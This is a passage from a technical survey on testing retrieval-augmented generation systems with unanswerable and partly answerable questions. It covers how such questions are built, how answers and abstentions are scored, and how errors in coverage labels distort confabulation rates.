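| One condition changed | How many hours a week can I work in term time on a course below degree level? | The 20-hour rule | 20 hours |

The driving licence question is easy to catch, either at retrieval, where similarity scores will be low, or at generation, where the passages contain nothing that resembles an answer. The question about August will get higher scores because it is about visas. If the pages give no processing times, though, the model can only answer by inventing a number, which a careful model may detect. The last question shares nearly all its words with the covered one, and the passage contains a figure for hours. Only the words "below degree level" show that the figure doesn't apply. SQuAD 2.0 pairs unanswerable questions with passages that contain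 a wrong answer of the right type, to make the questions similarly hard to detect.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, tested how well six open models notice that a true passage differs from the question in exactly one respect, such as the year, place or person. For example, a passage might give California's minimum wage for January 2016 when the question asks about January 2015. In a test on 200 questions, the models recognised only 62% of the passages as not applying, although every passage stated its year, place or subject explicitly.

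Models also switched to the passage's wrong answer on 29% of the multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly without any passage. The rate would probably be higher for a private knowledge base, because a model would not have learned the answers in training. But these were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones may handle conditions more accurately.

Newer models also struggle when the surrounding text is familiar. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a knowledge base built from the wiki for the video game Minecraft as of March 2025, and takes 300 of its 1,000 questions from pages created later. One question is how much protection copper horse armour gives. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper. UAEval4RAG, another benchmark, also takes some of its questions from news stories newer than its database.

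The models abstained correctly on between 13% and 88% of these questions, with Gemini 3 Flash at 71%. The researchers counted a response as wrong if it invented an answer or denied without evidence that the item existed. Each question opened with a short scenario about older features of the game, which drew the retriever towards familiar pages. Removing the scenarios raised the rate of correct abstention for all ten models. Related but useless passages probably account for much of this effect, though removing the scenario also makes a question shorter and simpler.

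Far questions can therefore make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose the visa assistant abstains on 99% of far questions and 50% of near ones. It would score 89% on a test with 80 far questions and 20 near ones. But its users mostly ask about visas, so the real proportions might be the reverse, which would lower the score to 60%. The same caution applies to the near-perfect scores that Brehme and Jatowt report for passages chosen to be irrelevant, and to results on queries from other subject areas, such as those Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used. Far questions also miss the more dangerous errors, because a student will notice strange advice about driving licences but has no reason to doubt an answer such as "20 hours".

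The perfect scores on EnterpriseRAG-Bench are the main counterevidence, since its questions were meant to fall just outside the documents. GPT-5.4 may handle such questions better than the models in the other studies. The questions may also be easier than intended, if a model told to write a question just beyond the documents usually changes more than one condition.

### How the two methods compare

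Written and collected questions can be more realistic than questions made unanswerable by deletion. RepliQA's question writers resembled users who know roughly what a page covers but not its details. After reading a snippet, MIRACL's annotators asked what they wanted to know. Questions drawn from newer wiki pages imitate what happens when documents fall out of date, as they do in every organisation. Model-written questions are less natural, and ELOQ's prompt asked for intentionally confusing ones.

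Proving that an answer is absent is harder without deletion, because nobody knows where the answer would have been. A person can check a 1,000-word article in a few minutes, but nobody can read half a million company files for each question. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the whole corpus, so they plan to correct their labels as other people's systems find new evidence. Deletion does not guarantee that a question is unanswerable either. After *Rethinking Agentic RAG* removed the gold passages for 400 HotpotQA questions, the two systems tested still answered 16% and 18% of them correctly, either from memory or from evidence remaining in the corpus.

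Dates are better evidence that an answer is absent. A March 2025 copy of the wiki is unlikely to contain the information in a July 2025 page about copper horse armour. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro still had a model search the old pages for each answer, then reviewed all the unanswerable questions themselves and found none that the old pages answered. Questions written from later pages also come with a correct answer, as do questions made by deleting documents. For a question like the one about the AC button, somebody would first have to find the answer elsewhere.

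The money and labour needed to produce these questions vary widely. Peng and colleagues spent about $80 generating their whole dataset, or less than half a cent per question. RepliQA's workers together earned 620 rupees per article, or about 11 million rupees for the set, and NoMIRACL took 31 annotators several months. Deleting the gold passages takes little work when they are already marked. A small organisation writing its own questions will probably spend most on the time of someone who knows the documents well enough to confirm that an answer isn't there.

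Deletion's clearest advantage is that the same question can appear in both covered and uncovered form, so its wording cannot reveal the label. When the two kinds of question are written separately, their wording can differ in ways that do. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro reduced this risk by writing both kinds with the same procedure and dropping questions with words such as "new" or "recently". They also compared three models as question writers and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording alone. Researchers can run a similar check by training a classifier to predict the label from the questions without the documents. If it does better than chance, the wording reveals something about the label.

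If the visa pages state the limits for both kinds of course, the university can combine the two methods. It deletes the rule for courses below degree level and asks both questions. Then it restores that rule, deletes the one for degree courses, and asks both questions again. Each question is covered once and uncovered once, and when it is uncovered, the other rule serves as the near-miss passage.

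## Questions the documents answer only in part

People often ask several things at once. Mohammadi describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires and whether a grade average is high enough. The assistant's material covers only the first two questions.

If each question gets only one label, the test builder must mark this question either answerable or unanswerable. Marking it answerable penalizes a system for admitting that it can't answer the third part, which rewards guessing. If it is marked unanswerable, a system gets full marks for abstaining entirely, even though it withheld two facts the student needed. The binary definition of sufficient context has the second problem because it treats partial context as insufficient.

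Questions that require a chain of steps pose a different problem. Suppose a resident asks which bus goes to the office that handles heating grants for her street. The council's assistant has to link the street to a ward, the ward to an office, the office to an address and the address to a bus route. If the documents lack only the bus route, the assistant can't answer the question, but the address would still help her. If they lack only the link from ward to office, every office's address and bus route is nearly useless to her, because she can't tell which office is hers. The documents support three of the four steps in both cases, so the share of supported steps is a poor guide to how much a system should tell her.

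### Scoring each part separately

Mohammadi's pilot study scores each part of a question on its own. He wrote five scenarios about British immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. The parts had to rest on different knowledge, so that there was a real boundary between them. (Where a question doesn't divide so neatly, a grader can count the facts in a reference answer one by one, which is called claim-level recall.)

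For each scenario he prepared six versions of the reference material: one for each part alone, one for the first and second parts, one for the first and third, and one for all three. That makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. The partial versions should also make it easy for a model to draw a conclusion about an uncovered part, as the health surcharge example does.

He ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model from 2024, five times on each case. He chose this over a cheaper single run at the most repeatable setting because he had found that setting unreliable. In one case, nine of ten runs on the same day gave the same answer, but all three runs six days later gave the opposite answer.

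Haiku 4.5 also served as the judge model and gave each part one of these verdicts:

| What the response does | Covered part | Uncovered part |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no claim | Unnecessary withholding | Correct withholding |
| Answers from the material only | Correct answer | – |
| Makes a claim the material doesn't support | Answer plus claim | Unsupported claim |

Refusals on safety or policy grounds get a sixth verdict, since counting them as withholding would make a model that refuses a lot look careful. An added claim counts against the model even if it is true. A hedged claim also counts, such as "I don't know, but it usually depends on X." Advice is allowed as long as it doesn't state a fact.

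Each model answered first with a plain prompt and then with an added instruction to use only the reference material and point out any part of the question it did not cover.

| | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1 8B, plain | Llama 3.1 8B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts handled correctly | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
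| Covered parts with an added claim | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Covered parts withheld | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Answering "I don't know" to everything would be correct for 40 of the 90 parts, a score of 0.44, the same as Llama's with the plain prompt. The plain-prompt results mostly reflect how the models behave without an instruction on how to use the material. Adding that instruction made Llama withhold answers to 7% of the parts it could have answered.

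Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. According to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with a flat "no". In another answer, "most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5, so a student with a 6.0 might not apply to a programme that would have accepted it. These errors are hard to notice because the answers are on the right subject and close to the source.

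The success of one instruction may not carry over to harder material. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 models with an explicit instruction to abstain, and they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. The gaps in Mohammadi's reference material are probably easier to notice because the material is short and may omit an uncovered part altogether, whereas a retriever often returns near-miss passages. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* also warns that simply removing evidence can leave clues to the label, such as how many words the question and the passages share.

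### Changing the judge

Mohammadi then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same responses. With the plain prompt, the rate of added claims on covered parts rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku and from 0.26 to 0.41 for Llama. The difference between the models in parts handled correctly (Haiku minus Llama) fell from 0.10 under the first judge, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.19, to −0.02 under Sonnet, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08. Haiku scored 0.30 and Llama 0.32, both below the program that always abstains.

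Much of the change probably comes from Haiku being a lenient judge in general, since Sonnet found many more added claims in Llama's answers too. Haiku may also favour its own answers as a judge. With the extra instruction, Haiku stayed ahead under both judges, 0.99 to 0.87 and then 0.90 to 0.81. The choice of judge therefore matters most for the plain prompt, where added claims are common.

His checks by hand suggest that the judges differed because it is much harder, for people and models, to tell whether an answer is slightly stronger than the source than whether a response answers a part, which is easy. In each of three rounds he labelled 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first round, before "answer plus claim" existed as a verdict, he and the Haiku judge agreed on 28 parts. In the second, after it was added, they agreed on 18, and five of the 12 disagreements were his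 mistakes. In the third, after he had clarified the rules, he agreed with Haiku on 20 parts and with Sonnet on 22.

The faithfulness score in RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, is the share of a response's statements that the context supports. Mohammadi used it to detect unsupported claims in 20 responses, 15 of which he had judged to contain at least one. All 20 scored below the maximum, and no cut-off separated those 15 from the other five. The metric therefore agreed with him on 15 responses, the same number as if it had flagged every response by default, while his own judge agreed with him on 19. RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because the context doesn't contain it. That makes sense for measuring how closely a response keeps to its context, but it lowers the score of a response that correctly admits a gap in the context.

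These results come from only 30 cases. One person wrote the cases, the rules and the hand labels, and both judges come from the same company. Haiku already scores 0.99 with the instruction, so the pilot can't be used to compare stronger models. It is better evidence for its scoring method than for how often current models make unsupported claims.

### Chains with steps outside the corpus

A researcher can hold a question fixed and vary how much of the evidence the model receives. *SURE-RAG* (2026) does this by pairing HotpotQA's multi-article questions with full, partial, misleadingly insufficient or irrelevant evidence. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) orders the contexts into a chain, along which a model should abstain until the evidence is sufficient and answer from then on. A model trained only to answer always did so when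 the evidence became sufficient, but it also answered at every earlier point, so it scored zero for switching correctly from abstaining to answering. The paper's training method scored 0.807. Scoring the whole chain can reveal that a model answers too early, even if its answers look perfect when the evidence is sufficient.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, write new questions that run past the edge of an existing corpus. They call them CRUMQs and make them as follows:

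1. A model extracts topics from the requests and gold documents that come with the corpus.
2. Software collects 200 recent articles on each topic from news, medical and preprint sites outside the corpus.
3. The software splits the gold documents and the outside articles into chunks. It then forms groups of two to six chunks, with at least one outside chunk in every group.
4. A model writes up to ten questions from each group, using information from several chunks. If every chunk is from outside, the question is fully uncovered. If at least one is from the corpus, the question is partly covered.
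5. The software searches the corpus with each question, and a model discards the question if the top ten chunks can answer it.
6. A model writes out the reasoning and discards questions with the wrong number of steps. It also checks, among other things, that the answer is correct and unique and that the question needs its context.

The researchers can make the questions harder by adding steps or by placing more of those steps outside the corpus. The recent articles make a model less likely to answer from memory, and the last step should prevent it from finding the right answer without connecting the facts. For example, if the council's documents mention only one bus route, a model could name it without working out which office the resident needs.

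Liu and colleagues measured this shortcut with a probe that estimates how much of its score a model could get without connecting the facts. The estimate was as high as 96.7% for MultiHop-RAG, an earlier set of multi-step questions about news, but at most 23.6% for CRUMQs. Systems, including those running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave fewer acceptable responses to CRUMQs than to questions from UAEval4RAG, and the share fell as the number of steps rose.

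Some of that difficulty may have little to do with missing evidence. When the models received all the necessary documents, including the outside ones, their best answer score was only 31.9, compared with 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. Either the questions are very hard even with full evidence, or some questions and reference answers are faulty. Llama 3.3 70B wrote and checked them, though the researchers reviewed a sample by hand. The check in step 5 can also miss evidence that ranks outside the search's top ten.

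The results also don't show how well systems handle the steps the corpus covers. Each response gets one verdict, so a system that reports two steps correctly and identifies the third as missing gets no separate credit for the first two. The published results are broken down only by the total number of steps, so they don't show how much harder a question becomes when the corpus lacks one more of its steps. Applying Mohammadi's verdicts to each step would help with both problems.

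### Gaps a system should bridge

A question can sometimes be answered even when the documents leave out a relevant fact. For example, the council's assistant could work out the missing savings limit from the story of the couple with £17,000, so abstaining would be an error.

In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called BRINK from gaps of this kind in knowledge graphs, where they can control which facts remain. For example, a graph may omit that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother but record that Jeremy Bieber is Justin's parent and that Jaxon is Jeremy's child.

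Software first searches each graph for rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one". It rates each rule by its confidence:

$$\text{confidence}(B \Rightarrow H) = \frac{\text{number of cases where } B \text{ and } H \text{ are both in the graph}}{\text{number of cases where } B \text{ is in the graph}}$$

Here *B* is the set of conditions and *H* is the conclusion. The researchers then deleted a conclusion, kept the facts that imply it, and had GPT-4 write a question about the deleted fact. They did this for a small graph of invented families and two large graphs of real-world facts, which gave 42,265 questions. They also replaced the names in the graphs with random numbers to stop models from answering from memory.

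When a question has several right answers, BRINK deletes only one from the graph. If someone has four brothers, for instance, the graph still lists three. Zhou and colleagues therefore report how often a system finds any right answer and, among those successes, how often it also finds the deleted one. The first measure alone can make the missing facts seem unimportant. Generate-on-Graph, a method designed for incomplete graphs, found at least one right answer to 60% of the family questions on the complete graph and 58% on the incomplete one, but the share of those successes that included the deleted answer fell from 96% to 28%.

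All six of the main systems also found the deleted answers less often on the incomplete graphs. Those trained on such graphs lost less than those that relied on prompts alone. In about 70% of the failures, the system retrieved no path to the answer, and in the rest it retrieved a path but still answered wrongly. One system, asked who Ian Holm's spouse was, retrieved the fact that she was Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage". These systems mostly used Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, so newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but they still couldn't use a path that the retriever didn't find.

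To confirm that the questions were answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave models the remaining facts and the rule that connects them. GPT-4o then gave the deleted answer 90% to 94% of the time, and GPT-3.5 84% to 88%. Models can therefore reach the answer, but the facts may not justify it. In one of the published examples, person 139 is the father of person 14, person 205 is the uncle of person 14, and the rule concludes that 205 is the brother of 139. Person 205 could just as well be the mother's brother. The researchers accept rules with a confidence as low as 0.3, though missing facts in the graph make a rule look less reliable than it is.

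For some BRINK questions, a cautious system would be right to abstain or to present its answer as a guess. The savings limit can be inferred, because the couple's story leaves only one possible figure. But if the documents contain nothing that implies the rule for a claimant who moves in with a relative, the system cannot find or infer it from them.

A system can separate these cases by listing the facts it needs before it answers. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Sun, 2026) describes a method called Certify that breaks a question into required facts, records which of them together imply others, and searches for each one. It accepts a passage only after checking that the passage is about the right person or thing. It then works out everything that follows from the facts it has found. If the answer follows, Certify returns the smallest set of passages that supports it, along with the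 derivation. Otherwise, it abstains and names the missing facts.

Answers based on these smaller sets of passages were 80% correct, compared with 57% for answers based on everything retrieved. Sun shows that the decision to answer is sound if the retrieval, the list of required facts and the links to passages are all correct. This condition is hard to meet because the system has to work out the list from the question alone. If the list omits a grant's age limit, the system may approve an answer that ignores age.

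### More than two levels of support

These cases need more labels than "sufficient" and "insufficient". Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026), as Mohammadi describes it, grades evidence on five levels, including one for partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. A test can then require an answer when the missing information can be inferred and an abstention when it can't. Zhang and Wu also report that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts. Conflict is a separate problem from a gap, since a model may have two passages that each seem to answer the question. If one council page gives a savings limit of £16,000 and another gives £10,000, the model should report both figures or find out which page is current.

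The benchmark still scores one answer per question, so it doesn't help with the admissions student. *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (2026) grades the support for each demand within a question instead:

$$S(d_i, E_Q) \in \{\text{satisfied}, \text{partial}, \text{conflicting}, \text{unmet}\}$$

Here *d_i* is one demand and *E_Q* is all the evidence selected for the question. Grading the evidence together matters because two passages may support a demand that neither supports alone. But the finer labels take more judgement, and Mohammadi's hand checks suggest that people and models will often disagree about borderline cases. The software in *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* uses only three labels. It records a partly supported demand as unmet, with a note of what the evidence supports and which conditions are missing. The note is probably more useful than the label to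 the model writing the answer.

### What a good partial answer looks like

Suppose a user asks about the health surcharge, but the documents don't mention what the payment buys. A good reply would tell the user that they must pay it and that their family has the same entitlement to healthcare as they do. It would add that the documents don't cover whether healthcare is then free, and might suggest where to check. It would keep any qualifiers in the source, such as "most" or "usually", and would not claim that the whole family gets free treatment.

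When a question requires a chain of steps, a good reply completes the steps that the documents cover and identifies the first one they don't. The resident would get the address of her office and learn that the documents don't list bus routes. If the reply relies on an inference, it should include the supporting facts so that she can judge whether the conclusion follows.

Mohammadi's scoring counts silence about an uncovered part of a question as correct withholding, so a system doesn't have to mention the gap. This keeps the verdicts simple, but it is too generous for real use. Someone who asked three questions may notice that only two have answers, but someone who asked for a summary has no list of questions to check it against.

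*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) studies that danger in company systems that limit which files each person can see. Its 72 tasks cover due diligence, compliance audits and security incidents. Each task has two reference answers, one based on all the files and one based on the files the user may see. A system can enforce the access rules perfectly and still mislead. For example, if a buyer's analyst asks about a company's legal risks and the system can't open the litigation files for that analyst, a summary of the contracts could suggest that there are no lawsuits. The system could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that the summary leaves out files the analyst can't open, unless the existence of those files is itself confidential.

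## Deciding which questions are covered

Every score on a test with partial coverage depends on labels that record whether the knowledge base contains the evidence needed to answer each question. If a label is wrong, the test can count a well-supported answer as a confabulation, or a justified abstention as a failure.

Researchers label questions as covered or not covered at two levels. A corpus-level label is based on the whole knowledge base, while a context-level label is based only on the passages in the prompt. For example, if a council's documents give 31 March as the closing date for heating grants, a resident's question about that date is covered at the corpus level, but it is covered at the context level only if the passages in the prompt include the date.

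| What happens | Corpus-level label | Context-level label |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever finds the page with the date | Covered | Sufficient |
| The retriever finds only a page on eligibility | Covered | Insufficient |
| The council has deleted the date, and the retriever finds only the page on eligibility | Uncovered | Insufficient |

The retrieval miss in the second row changes the context-level label but not the corpus-level one.

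Corpus-level and context-level labels can produce very different scores. Suppose the documents cover 800 of 1,000 questions and the retriever supplies the evidence for 640 of them. A model that abstains on exactly the other 360 makes no abstention errors at the context level, but 160 of its abstentions are over-abstentions at the corpus level. Context-level labels also change with every new retriever, while corpus-level labels change only when someone edits the documents.

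### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give the context-level label a definition. For a question *Q* and a context *C*:

$$\text{sufficient}(Q, C) \iff \text{there is some } A' \text{ that is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

"Plausible" means the answer is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. That condition is too weak by itself, because most passages about a person mention some place. Joren and colleagues also require the context to contain everything needed for a definitive answer, so an incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory context is insufficient.

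Two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), illustrate the difference between relevant and sufficient passages in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* by asking which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is relevant but insufficient, while one that places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient.

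Joren and colleagues work through three harder cases:

- **Multi-step questions.** A reader may combine facts but may not invent a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it identifies his mother as Alice and adds that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
- **Ambiguous questions.** Someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This is sufficient, because the context separates the two people and answers the question for each.
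- **Ambiguous contexts.** "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

The last case relies on the reader knowing that no train runs from Texas to France. The definition therefore allows some common knowledge, but a context is insufficient if it lacks specialised knowledge that the question requires. People must judge what counts as common knowledge, so two careful people could label the same context differently.

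The definition requires only that some answer exists, not that it match the reference answer, which is the one the test's creators recorded as correct. This is the main difference from entailment, which is a test of whether the context supports a particular answer. A context that entails the reference answer is sufficient, but a sufficient context may support a different answer. For example, the reference answer may concern one of two people with the same name while the context describes the other.

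The label doesn't require a reference answer, so a deployed system can also use it on questions from real users. But a sufficient context can be wrong. If the council's only page on the savings limit is two years out of date, the context is sufficient, but the resident gets the wrong figure.

### How accurately software can label contexts

Joren and colleagues tested whether software could apply the definition by comparing five methods on 115 questions and contexts that they had labelled by hand. They chose difficult examples, in which insufficient contexts often named the right people or places. Two of the methods used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with a prompt telling it to list the questions it would have to settle, answer them in turn and then decide. One version of the prompt included a worked example and the other did not. The third method was FLAMe, a smaller Google model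 trained to grade text. The last two methods need the reference answer. One is TRUE-NLI, an entailment model, and the other searches the context for the words of the answer.

The published rates imply that 62 contexts were sufficient and 53 insufficient, which gives these error counts:

| Method | Accuracy | Sufficient contexts rejected | Insufficient contexts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
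| FLAMe | 87.8% | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 8 | 7 |
| TRUE-NLI (entailment) | 82.6% | 17 | 3 |
| Search for the answer's words | 80.9% | 15 | 7 |

The entailment model rarely accepts an insufficient context, but it rejects more than a quarter of the sufficient ones, partly because it is designed to accept only contexts that support the reference answer. The word search does surprisingly well for such a simple method.

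With only 115 items, Gemini's eight errors are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 4% to 13%. Newer evidence suggests that the task can be much harder. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* ran the same prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, using pairs of examples that differed only in whether the evidence was sufficient. The model gave both examples the same label, and so got at least one wrong, in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Gemini's error rates on the 115 items would produce such ties in only about 13% of pairs if its errors were independent. The prompt also requires a capable model. Counting each tie as half right, GPT-6 Luna ranked the example with sufficient evidence higher in 78% of pairs, compared with 54% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 50% for chance.

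Joren and colleagues used the Gemini method to check three standard datasets. It labelled 55.4% of their sample from Musique, a set of multi-step questions, as insufficient, although they had drawn all 500 questions from the part meant to be answerable. In FreshQA, where people had picked web pages to support each answer, it labelled 77.4% of contexts as sufficient. A researcher who assumed that every context in these datasets was sufficient would count many justified abstentions as over-abstentions.

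The Musique figure may be too high. None of the 115 test items came from Musique, and even GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, scored only 79% on pairs from that dataset.

The share of sufficient contexts can also differ within one dataset. In HotpotQA, more than 88% of the contexts in the training set were sufficient, compared with 44% in the development set, which researchers use for testing. A model trained on HotpotQA would therefore receive insufficient contexts far more often in testing than in training, a distribution shift that is easy to miss because both sets come from the same dataset.

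### A looser rule for partly covered questions

Song and colleagues use a different context-level rule in Trust-Align, their method for training models to answer from documents or abstain. They break each reference answer into claims and label a question answerable if the retrieved documents entail at least one claim.

The student who asks an admissions assistant about a degree, an English test and a grade average shows how this differs from sufficient context:

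| What the retrieved documents support | Sufficient context? | Answerable under Trust-Align? |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | Yes | Yes |
| Two of the three parts | No | Yes |
| None of the parts | No | No |
| A definite answer to every part, but not the reference answer | Yes | No |

When the documents support two parts, answering "I don't know" is correct under the first rule and an excessive refusal under the second. Under either rule, a test has to check the parts separately.

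Even this looser rule leaves many questions unanswerable. Song and colleagues used test sets with five retrieved passages per question. Under the rule, 610 of 948 questions were answerable in ASQA, 295 of 1,000 in QAMPARI, whose questions each have many answers, and 207 of 1,000 in ELI5, whose questions call for long explanations. Requiring support for every claim could only lower these numbers.

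The ELI5 count may also be too low because a long explanation can be good without containing any of the three claims in the reference answer. The rule would label a question unanswerable even if the documents contained such an explanation. Sufficient context avoids this error because it accepts any definite answer.

### Missing gold passages and missing evidence

Another method takes less work because it reuses the gold passages that human annotators have already marked. If the prompt contains none of them, the researcher labels the context insufficient. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) shows that this method becomes less reliable as retrieval improves.

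In one of their examples, the question is why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retriever found a passage explaining that the meters use an enzyme that reacts only with D-glucose. The passage came from a document that the dataset listed as irrelevant, although the gold document contains the same words. Under the shortcut, a model that answered correctly would lose marks and one that abstained would gain them.

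Kochergin and Konovalov tested the shortcut on 858 questions from conversations, using four retrievers. They used phi-4 to judge whether each context supported the reference answer. The weakest retriever put a gold passage in the top five for 28% of the questions, and the strongest did so for 82%. Among contexts without a gold passage, the share that contained the answer was 28% for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. When contexts with partial support are excluded, the shortcut's "insufficient" label was right 68% of the time for the weakest retriever and 10% for the strongest.

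A strong retriever rarely fails to find useful evidence, so few contexts are truly insufficient. Most contexts without a gold passage therefore contain the evidence in another passage.

Three checks make it unlikely that a lenient judge fully explains this pattern. When the researchers paired questions with passages from other conversations, phi-4 accepted only 4% of the pairs. A blind review by a model from another company found the same decline, from 70% to 21%. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly from the disputed contexts, but only 1% without documents. The size of the effect is less certain, because the judges often disagreed about individual contexts.

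The dataset may also exaggerate the problem. Its creators added passages that resembled the gold ones and assumed that these passages did not answer the questions, but many did. However, the shortcut's accuracy also fell on MTRAG, from 72% to 50%, and MTRAG is a set of human-labeled conversations with no added passages.

These errors affect comparisons between systems. Kochergin and Konovalov listed 258 comparisons that a study of abstention might report, such as whether one model abstains more often than another. Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them.

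### Proving that evidence is absent

One passage is enough to prove that a knowledge base covers a question, but proving that it doesn't requires ruling out every passage, alone and in combination. Nobody can read all of a large company's files for each question.

Annotators of large collections therefore read only what a search returns, so any relevant passages it misses go unlabelled. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a follow-up to MTRAG, acknowledges that its data are probably biased towards the one retriever that supplied passages to the annotators. Kochergin and Konovalov found a similar problem in the original MTRAG. Their best retriever returned 109 contexts that had no gold passage but, according to phi-4, did contain the answer. In 56 of them, the evidence came only from passages the annotators had never seen for that question.

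Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe a way to search harder without labelling everything. They work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and their method checks a deployed RAG system for evidence its retriever has missed:

1. The system answers a question as usual, and the software keeps the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. A language model lists the topics they cover. It also records names, numbers and dates from the question and the answer.
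3. The model writes five new questions about relevant topics that are missing from the list. Each must contain one of the recorded names, numbers or dates, so that it does not become too vague.
4. The system's own retriever fetches 50 passages for each new question. A judge model decides whether each passage adds a topic, repeats a known one, contradicts what is there or is irrelevant.
5. The software adds the new topics to the list and repeats the search, for up to three rounds. If the system originally abstained for lack of evidence, the search continues for at least two rounds.

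On 100 Musique questions, Re:CAP found 90% of the gold passages while examining an average of 238 passages per question. Taking the top 500 results from a single search of the same kind found 77%. Asking different questions therefore works better than looking further down one list of results.

On TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers with hundreds of relevant documents per topic, 21% of the relevant documents that Re:CAP found were missing from the top 500 results of all three standard searches. Human readers examined 123 documents from TREC-COVID and Musique that those searches had missed, and judged that 79% added something relevant to the system's original answer. The original answers were therefore incomplete, but the first set of passages may still have been enough to answer the questions.

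In another test, Joshi and colleagues removed gold passages from the first search results while leaving them in the corpus. Re:CAP found at least 98% of them again. The test was fairly easy because the retriever had already found those passages once.

Re:CAP can show that a question labelled uncovered is actually covered, but it cannot prove that a question is uncovered. Joshi and colleagues say that it measures gaps in retrieval, not gaps in the corpus. A failed search is still useful evidence that a question is uncovered. Suppose the first search finds nothing for 100 questions, 30 of which the documents do cover. If further probing finds the evidence for 27 of those, only 3 of the remaining 73 questions, about 4%, are wrongly labelled uncovered. In practice the share could be higher, because evidence that one search misses is often hard to find with another.

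The method costs $0.59 to $2.05 per question on the public datasets, so checking a 500-question test would cost roughly $300 to $1,000. A test builder could save money by running it only on the questions labelled uncovered.

### What a 7% label error does to a score

The effect of a 7% error rate, like Gemini's on the 115 items, depends on how many questions the knowledge base doesn't cover and on what the test counts as a confabulation.

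Take 1,000 questions, of which 800 are covered and 200 uncovered. Suppose a system answers every covered question correctly, confabulates on 40 of the uncovered ones and abstains on the other 160. Its true confabulation rate on uncovered questions is 20%. A judge model then labels the questions and gets 7% of each group wrong:

- It labels 56 covered questions as uncovered.
- It labels 14 uncovered questions as covered, leaving 186 that it correctly labels as uncovered.

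The group labelled uncovered now contains 242 questions. If the 14 lost questions are typical, the system confabulated on about 37 of the 186 uncovered questions that remain. It also gave correct, supported answers to the 56 covered questions in the group. A strict test that counts every answer in this group as a confabulation will report 93 of 242, or 38%, which is almost double the true rate. Even a perfect system would appear to confabulate on 56 of the 242 questions, or 23%.

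A test that counts only wrong answers has the opposite problem. It leaves out the 56 correct answers but still includes those questions in the total, so the result is 37 out of 242, or 15%.

For the strict test, the measured rate *m* is

$$m = \frac{u(1-e)\,c + (1-u)\,e}{u(1-e) + (1-u)\,e}$$

where *u* is the share of questions that are uncovered, *e* is the label error and *c* is the true confabulation rate. The distortion grows as uncovered questions become rarer. With the same 7% error and true rate of 20%, the strict test reports 26% when half the questions are uncovered and 67% when only one in twenty is. A test that imitates a well-stocked knowledge base therefore needs more accurate labels than one with equal numbers of covered and uncovered questions.

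A researcher can partly correct for the error by labelling a sample by hand. Let *p* be the share of questions that the judge labels uncovered, *q₁* its accuracy on uncovered questions and *q₀* its accuracy on covered ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the standard relationship between a measured share and the true one, which here is *p* = *q₁u* + (1 − *q₀*)(1 − *u*). Solving for the true share gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

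$$u = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.242 + 0.93 - 1}{0.93 + 0.93 - 1} = 0.20$$

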